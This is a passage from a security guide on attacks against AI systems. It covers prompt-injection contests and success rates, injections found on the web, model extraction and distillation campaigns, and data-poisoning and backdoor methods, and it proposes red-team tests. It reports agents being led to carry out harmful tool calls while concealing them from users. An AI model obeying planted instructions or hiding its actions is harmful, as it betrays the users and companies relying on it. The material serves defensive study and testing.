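PIGuard resisted the adapted attack best, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. Filters had trouble because many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously malicious and presented the attacker's request as a company policy or as a step needed to finish the user's task.

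Training a model to resist injection did no better. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained this way. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks, but the adapted search reached 96%. The choice of model made more difference. The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the adapted one succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised this figure, but they did not test this.

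When the search attacked a filter, it had an advantage over the shop's thief because it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The thief sees only whether a useful reply arrives, but a thief who knows which filter the shop uses can often buy or download a copy and practise on it.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. A company with two testers may therefore miss attacks that hundreds of contestants would find.

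### Success rates in two public contests

Zou and colleagues describe a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical assistant with access to patient records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which got an agent to break its rules. Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with indirect injection and 5.7% of those with direct attacks. The gap may partly reflect which scenarios and contestants used each method, since the methods were not randomly assigned.

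The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per scenario, the attacks made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. These results show how effective a collection of proven attacks can be, but they would overstate the chances of an attacker who starts from nothing.

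In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues, with co-authors from the British and American government AI institutes, published results from a newer contest limited to indirect injection. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

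Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so even the most resistant models kept failing occasionally as the contest went on. Participants eventually found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main-round scenarios, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These lower rates do not prove that models had improved since 2025. Zou and colleagues divided successes by the number of sessions, each of which could contain several attempts, whereas Dziemian and colleagues divided by the number of attempts. The rules and scenarios also differed. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and most ran with reasoning mode off, so a company using a newer model needs its own measurements.

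Participants in the 2026 contest saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover or guess these details. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound does not cover an attacker who sends a second email after studying the reply to the first.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate per attempt says little until one knows how many attempts the attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

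1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for a better-than-even chance. The table applies the formula to this example and to the lowest and highest rates from the 2026 contest.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
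| 8.5% | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. Attackers learn from failures and reuse what works, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the 2026 contest, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, telling the model in each that it was inside a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Sudden jumps in successes against some models coincided with the discovery of such templates.

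An attacker who repeats a bad attack, however, may succeed much less often than the formula predicts. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one text in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it a hundred times then has a 1% chance of success, rather than the predicted 63%. The defender may also block the sender after the tenth strange email. Even the automated search, which kept revising its text, usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries.

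Scenarios differ in difficulty. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, an average of 324 in each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had been independent, with a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would be expected to have at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants didn't divide their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the difference, but the rest is probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. A red team should therefore report results for each scenario as well as the average.

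### Injections found outside the laboratory

State-backed groups already use direct injection against AI developers' safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes how UNC2814, while looking for flaws in routers and other devices, told Gemini to act as a security expert. Google discusses UNC2814 among groups linked to China and North Korea, and calls the false persona "a simple form of prompt injection". The shop can learn very little from this case because the safeguards belonged to Google.

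The best evidence on indirect injection comes from the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public archive from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the matches to exclude news articles and tutorials about the subject, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

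Most were nothing like EchoLeak. In the main archive, the site's own operator had planted about 80% of them, often to interfere with programs that copy its content. Across all sources, these were the main purposes (one injection could have several):

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
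| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of the 13 attempts to steal data were meant to make a model reveal its system prompt, and four were aimed at other secrets. In the promotion group, 48 injections were meant to help job applicants get past AI screening. Another 157 were meant to make an agent run commands, some of them destructive. These figures count the injections people planted, and the study does not show that any of them harmed a real company.

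Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials. The rate was 3.9% when software reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when it passed on a snapshot that preserved the page's structure. Plain text removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. The shop may have the same weakness if its software strips the formatting from customers' emails before the assistant reads them.

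The study probably undercounts skilled attackers. It looked for known English phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and Aim's researchers had worded their email to avoid such phrases. The archive also excludes private mailboxes and may miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues cite a separate Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Public evidence of data theft by indirect injection is still scarce, so a red team that rehearses it relies mainly on research.

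### Three attackers, three tests

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and TeamPCP compromised AI software without having to deceive a model, and the Amazon Q intruder delivered instructions through an altered release. The injections below are therefore hypothetical, even where the attacker's goal comes from a real case.

| | Patient state-backed group | Criminal seeking credentials | Hacktivist seeking an embarrassing reply |
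|---|---|---|---|
| Type of injection | Indirect, aimed at a chosen employee's assistant | Indirect, in text that many companies' assistants will read | Direct, through the public chat window |
| Attempts | A few on the target, after long practice elsewhere | Thousands, spread over many victims | As many as the service allows |
| Success | Data leaves and nobody notices | A working key reaches the attacker | One reply worth publishing |
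| Need for concealment | Throughout | Until the attacker has used the key | None |

To imitate the state-backed group, the team first develops its attack on a private copy of the assistant. It might then send the live assistant five emails over a month, stopping if an employee reports one. The choice of practice model matters. In the 2026 contest, 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that practises on an easy substitute may conclude too quickly that the real assistant is safe. The team should count an attack as successful only if decoy data reaches its server and neither the assistant's answer nor the company's monitoring reveals the theft.

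A criminal does not care which victim falls for the attack. If a text works 0.5% of the time and reaches the assistants of 1,000 companies, the criminal can expect five successes. In general, *k* attempts that each succeed with probability *p* produce an average of *kp* successes, even when the attempts are not independent. The red team can plant one text, with small variations, in places that a coding assistant reads, such as the description of a software package. A decoy key on the test computer raises an alarm when somebody uses it. The team checks whether the company can recognise and block the remaining variations after the first alarm, since the criminal would keep using a text that works.

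To play the hacktivist, a tester opens the shop's chat window and tries to get an offensive or absurd answer. Separated permissions offer no protection, because the answer itself does the damage, and an employee can't approve every message in a live chat. A hacktivist loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, so the team should report how many conversations it took to get such an answer and whether the shop slowed or blocked the tester. Two employees should agree beforehand on what would count as embarrassing, or the testers will be tempted to count every odd reply. The team can also give the shop one real screenshot and one forgery, and time how long the staff take to find out from their logs which conversation took place.

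## Model extraction and theft

A competitor can copy much of what a model does by sending it ordinary questions and keeping the answers. People often call this stealing the model, but they also use the phrase for calculating a model's parameters from its answers and for breaking in to copy the file that holds them. Each method needs different access and leaves different traces.

| | Parameter recovery | Distillation | Weight theft |
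|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | All the parameters of a small model, or a fraction of a large one's | A new model that behaves similarly on the subjects covered | The exact model |
| Access | Query access, usually with numerical output | Query access; plain text is enough | A staff account or a break-in |
| Traces | Many queries with unusual settings | Many similar prompts, often from many accounts | Logins and a very large file transfer |
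| Evidence against large AI developers | Researchers, with permission | Developers and US agencies report campaigns | A few thefts and leaks |

### Solving for a model's parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that returned a confidence value with every prediction. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the online shop uses one to estimate the probability *p* that a refund request is fraudulent. It has two inputs: *x*₁ is 1 if the customer's account is new, and *x*₂ is 1 if the customer has sent a photo of the damage. The model is:

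*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

The attacker wants the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the bias, *b*. The formula looks awkward to solve, but the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), are equal to *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, and three answers are enough:

| Inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
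| (0, 0) | 62.2% | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 92.4% | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 37.8% | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

The bias is 0.5, and subtracting it from the other two log-odds gives weights of 2 and −1. The attacker can now calculate, without querying the shop, that a new customer with a photo scores 81.8%.

Copying a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, provided that each query adds information the others lack. The amount of training data doesn't affect this number. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for models they had trained on public data, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. They used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of the inputs they tested.

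The shop could return only "approved" or "refused", without a confidence value. The researchers could still copy models that gave no confidence values, but some types took up to 100 times as many queries. A fraudster who has to file a refund request for every query would probably attract attention before he finished copying the model. If he did get a copy, he could test false claims on it in private and send the shop only those that passed.

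### Finding a production model's hidden size

Nobody can solve for a large language model this way, because it has billions of parameters and many non-linear layers, but its last step is linear. The model condenses what it has computed about a prompt into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a score, or logit, for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. The hidden size *h* is usually a few thousand, while *l* is in the tens of thousands or more.

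In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference to find *h*. In a toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two, suppose one prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and another produces (0, 1, 1, 3). Every later list of scores must be a mixture of these two. For example, (2, 1, 5, 5) is twice the first plus the second. The rank of the collection is the largest number of lists of which none is a mixture of the others. Here it is two, which equals the hidden size.

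For a real model, the attacker sends more than *h* random prompts and puts the scores into a matrix *Q*. Since *Q* equals *W* multiplied by a matrix with only *h* rows, the rank of *Q* cannot exceed *h*, and in practice it nearly always equals *h*. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so the attacker computes the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

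Commercial services did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers picked a reference token and raised four others until all five appeared in the answer. After subtracting the bias, they knew the four scores relative to the reference. They repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary and tested it, with permission, on five OpenAI models:

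| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The last layer is a small part of a model, though. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total. The attacker also recovers it only up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, which is roughly like having a map without knowing its scale or which way is north. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the next one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that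 the pattern of outputs can also reveal the size of a bottleneck beneath the last layer, but not the weights.

OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the bias setting, or at least preventing customers from combining it with log-probabilities, which would make the attack cost about ten times as much. They also showed how a provider could add false dimensions to mislead an attacker. The researchers warn that other settings, such as those that control randomness, could leak the same scores, so a red team can rerun the attack whenever its company adds a setting to the API.

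### How distillation works

A company that wants a useful competitor to a model doesn't need its parameters. In distillation, a "student" model learns to give the answers that a "teacher" gave. The copier sends the teacher a prompt *x* and stores the answer, a sequence of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to *y*ₙ. The student then reads the prompt and part of the answer and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicted the teacher's choices:

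*L* = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.30 to the loss *L*, compared with 0.92 at 40%. The training software calculates how each of the student's parameters affects *L*, changes them all slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next answer.

A student can learn more when the teacher's probabilities are available, for example that "refund" had a probability of 70% and "exchange" 25%. The loss then becomes −Σₜ Σᵥ *q*ₜ(*v*) ln *p*ₜ(*v*), where *q*ₜ(*v*) and *p*ₜ(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give token *v* at step *t*. Hiding the probabilities makes distillation less efficient, but text alone is enough to train a student.

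People who copy models especially want reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. The answer to a math problem may be a single number, while the trace contains hundreds of tokens that show the method. Partly for this reason, developers often show customers only a summary of the trace.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google sells a service for this. Distillation counts as extraction when the larger model's owner has not agreed to it.

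### Campaigns against Gemini and Claude

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts instructed Gemini to write its reasoning in the user's language. Google inferred from the range of questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces, but it doesn't say how much a student model could have learned from the answers the senders received.

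Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | Basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
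| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek is probably the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Besides collecting answers to imitate, it used some prompts to have Claude grade responses against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

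Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. A single prompt could look harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

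Anthropic states its attributions with high confidence and says other companies saw some of the same activity. It has not published the metadata, so outsiders have to take its word for the attributions.

### The September 2026 advisory

The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024, and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

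According to the agencies, the companies bought access from "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell American models and hide where requests come from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that StepFun balanced its requests across a pool of employees' accounts. If one route closed, software switched to another. MiniMax tried prompt injection to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

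The agencies mapped this behaviour to ATLAS, from the acquisition of accounts and infrastructure to the removal of data. They found four practices that the catalogue did not cover:

- evading regional and subscription limits with pooled accounts
- routing all requests through one central system
- automatically removing identifying metadata
- choosing the cheapest route for each request

SecureWorld includes transfer stations in the ATLAS mapping, while Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists them among the techniques outside it. MITRE's sub-technique AI Service Proxies covers commercial resellers, so it fits transfer stations better than it fits UNC5673's private relays.

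The advisory states that DeepSeek used a list of models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of this discrepancy. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits such use. These problems don't disprove the campaigns, but they suggest that an analyst should check the lists before copying them into a profile.

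The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic's report. Both describe MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, and the agencies refer to companies' disclosures about proxy networks.

### How much distillation explains

Chinese officials reject the accusations. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. People also disagree about how much the copied answers contributed to the companies' models, and the argument became heated over Moonshot's Kimi K3.

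Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news article, describes the evidence public at the time. Users had shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them.

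*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Greenblatt's analysis is evidence that K3 learned from text written by Claude. It can't establish how much worse K3 would be without that text, or who collected it, since people post Claude's answers all over the web. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot presented K3. That leaves time to fine-tune K3 on Fable 5's answers, but hardly enough to base all of K3's training on them.

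A rough calculation also seems to support the sceptics. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek contained 10,000 tokens, which is a generous estimate, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of V3's training data. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and a small amount of good data late in training can have a large effect. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces generated with R1, and reported much better reasoning.

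The accusers cite access to advanced chips as well as distillation. Anthropic writes that extraction on this scale requires such chips, and Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia hardware. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because the company supports export controls on chips and maintains that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data, but SecureWorld points out that they offer no independent estimate.

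The best test would be to train the same model again without the disputed answers, but only the accused companies could do that. A weaker test may come with time. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios' argument in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. If developers cut off access and the Chinese companies keep up anyway, "critical core" was an exaggeration. For now, an analyst might grade the existence of the campaigns B2 and the claim about their importance B3 (possibly true).

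### A company as the attacker

These companies don't fit the profiles of state-backed groups or criminals. They want better products for less money, employ people who know how to train models, and sell the results openly under their own names. In February, Google reported extraction attempts by researchers and by private companies around the world, so a profile should not be limited to China.

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not mean that the government ordered the activity, and the advisory presents no direct evidence that it did. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing, which is a stronger claim. The profile should keep the agencies' wording.

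| Field | Company that distils without permission |
|---|---|
| Goal | Better models at lower cost (inferred) |
| Resources | Professional AI researchers; paid proxies (observed). Budget: empty |
| Starting access | Query access through resellers and pooled accounts (observed) |
| Knowledge | How to train models and which data is valuable (inferred). The target's weights: none (assumed) |
| TTPs | Spreading similar prompts over many accounts, eliciting reasoning, moving quickly to new models (observed) |
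| Tolerance of being caught | High for losing accounts; lower for exposure that could lead to sanctions (inferred) |
| Direction by a government | Empty |

Companies publicly identified as extracting models could face much heavier consequences than losing some accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for extraction and authorise sanctions against them.

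The term "theft" is disputed. Distillation without permission breaks the provider's terms, but the copier pays for answers that the service is designed to give. CyberScoop notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the developers trained on their work illegally. The red team can leave this dispute to lawyers, because its employer wants to know whether the copying would work.

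For the exercise, the main difference between a developer copying a model and a criminal with a stolen key is that the developer cares about the quality of every answer. The criminal can resell poor access, but a developer that trains on poor answers damages its own model, so it checks for them. The agencies report that the companies use quality tests to detect countermeasures.

### Weight theft

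Attackers who steal the weights get the exact model and can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't ban their accounts, limit their queries or degrade the answers. They can also fine-tune away its safety restrictions. But they have to break in or recruit an insider, and RAND designed its attacker levels for operations of this kind. Linwei Ding's access let him take valuable secrets from Google for a year, but he took chip and software designs, not a model.

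The size of a model's weight file gives the defender a chance to detect its theft. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are openly available, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A secret model of that size stored at one byte per parameter would occupy 2.8 terabytes, and copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than two and a half days. A red team can put a dummy file of the same size next to the real one and try to move it out, first at full speed and then in small pieces over several weeks, recording how much has left before anyone reacts. API monitoring would not detect this kind of theft because the thief never sends the model a prompt.

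### Rehearsing extraction

A red team can test distillation by trying to copy its own company's model. For a model tuned for financial analysis, which Google gives as an example of a likely target, the team would set up test accounts, collect answers, and train a small student model on them. It would delete the answers and the student model after the test. Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's approval in advance and deleted their data. If the requests pass through a cloud platform or another company's service, that company must also agree. The team should build its own imitation of a transfer station, because buying from a real one would put money and company data into the grey market.

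#### Query budget

The team needs separate limits on money and time. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction. Tokens determine what an attack costs, while the number of queries determines how long it takes under the service's rate limits. A campaign of 100,000 prompts, the size of the one against Gemini, would cost $2,000, assuming 2,000 tokens per prompt and answer combined and a price of $10 per million tokens. Almost any competitor could afford that, so price alone won't protect the company.

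#### Account spread

Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account. The team can send its 100,000 prompts from one account, then from ten, then from 150, which brings the number per account close to that average. In the third run it should mix in ordinary requests, as the resellers did. A monitor that checks each account separately may catch the first run and miss the third.

#### Quality of the student

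Copying is harmful only if the student learns something. The team therefore sets aside a few hundred financial questions that it never sends during collection, and uses them to test the teacher and the student. In an invented example, the teacher gets 75% right and the student starts at 40%, so the gap is 35 percentage points:

| Answers collected | Student's score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
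| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 60% |

The team also needs a control, a second student trained on the same number of answers from a model whose terms permit such training. If the control reaches 54%, the company's own answers contributed only 7 of the 21 points. Without the control, the team would attribute all 21 points to copying, including the 14 that the competitor could have gained legally.

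The inputs used to compare a copy with the original also matter. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement between the two both on realistic inputs and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. A competitor cares mostly about realistic inputs, while an attacker who copies a fraud filter to find gaps in it also cares about unusual ones.

#### Time to detection

The agencies' warning signs include use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, accounts that behave alike, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. The team records when the first alarm goes off, when somebody connects the accounts, and when the last account stops working. It should measure each of these in answers collected as well as in hours. In the example above, an alarm after 10,000 answers would come after the student had already gained 18 of its 21 points.

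The team can then imitate MiniMax by moving half its traffic to a new model version on the day the company being tested releases it. The team then checks whether the monitoring still detects the campaign.

#### Cost to honest users

The agencies advise providers to alter their answers to suspected copiers by giving less detailed reasoning, varying the style, taking a different correct route to the same result, or using a weaker model. They recommend not telling the account holder, since a copier would then switch to another account. They also mention differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to outputs and can make the model less accurate. Providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes, according to Help Net Security, but they first have to recognise these users.

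Bulk use by an honest customer can look much like an attempt to copy the model. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other accounts will flag 900 copiers and 4,995 honest customers. If the service gives flagged customers worse answers without telling them, about 85% of those affected will be honest.

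The team can measure how often the detector flags legitimate customers by running it on their past traffic, especially traffic from large companies, universities and people who test models for a living. It then retrains the copier's student model on degraded answers and runs the ordinary test on the degraded model that flagged customers receive. If the student's score falls from 61% to 57% while the customers' model falls from 75% to 70%, the defence has hurt wrongly flagged customers more than the copier. The team should also have the people running the extraction try to detect the change by repeating questions whose answers they already know. If they notice within an hour and move to fresh accounts, only the wrongly flagged customers will still be using the degraded model.

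## Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker writes text that a model learns from or reads. Where the text enters the system determines who can write it, how much they have to write, and how long they must wait for an effect.

| Where the data enters | Who can write there | How much they need | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the developer collects | About 250 documents, for a very simple backdoor | After the developer trains and releases a new model |
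| Fine-tuning examples and feedback | Contractors, data suppliers and staff; customers, if the developer trains on their ratings | As few as 100 examples in one experiment; unclear for feedback | After the next round of fine-tuning |
| Retrieved documents | Website owners, wiki editors, product reviewers, staff | One to five texts per question | When the text is in the index and somebody asks the question |
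| An agent's stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads before it saves a note | Possibly a single note | In a later conversation, perhaps weeks afterwards |

### Getting text into the training data

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns mostly from public web pages. Researchers used to study poisoning by adding bad examples to a dataset themselves, which did not show whether an outsider could add them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could.

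The first attack uses expired domain names. Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, which each user downloads later. By then some website owners have let their domains lapse, so anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. In each of ten datasets, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 pictures.

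The researchers bought six domains from each of these datasets and logged the requests to see whether anybody still downloaded the data. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned a "not found" error to every request, so nobody received a poisoned image. They tested the effect of poisoning by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. An image-recognition model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time.

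Poisoning Wikipedia requires good timing rather than money. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit stays in the snapshot if it is live when the software copies the article. The software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use past snapshots to estimate when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict this to within about 30 minutes. Using these predictions and the time volunteers took to undo edits, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

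They also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain trick, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

Defences exist for both attacks. Dataset publishers can include a digital fingerprint of each picture so that the download software rejects any picture that has changed, and six of the datasets now do so. This check also rejects many good pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, presumably because websites had resized or recompressed the rest. Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. The researchers estimate that a one-day delay would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

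In the nearest real case, Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and it reportedly ended up in DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as proof that such attacks already happen, but their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek would have to disclose its training data before anyone else could confirm that the text caused the model's behaviour.

### How a model learns a backdoor

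To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and writes documents in which the target behaviour always follows it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) chose one of the simplest possible target behaviours, producing gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

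As in distillation, the training software adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gave the next token a low probability. Random tokens can't be predicted, so the average loss on them is lowest when the model gives every possible token the same probability. With 200,000 possible tokens, each random token then adds 12.2 to the loss. A model that assigns probabilities suited to an English sentence might give some random token a probability of one in a billion, which adds 20.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards equal probabilities after the trigger. Elsewhere, the model keeps writing normally because ordinary documents still train it to predict normal text.

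The trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, so clean documents seldom counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. This may explain why more clean text did so little to prevent the backdoor.

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of them received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, received either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

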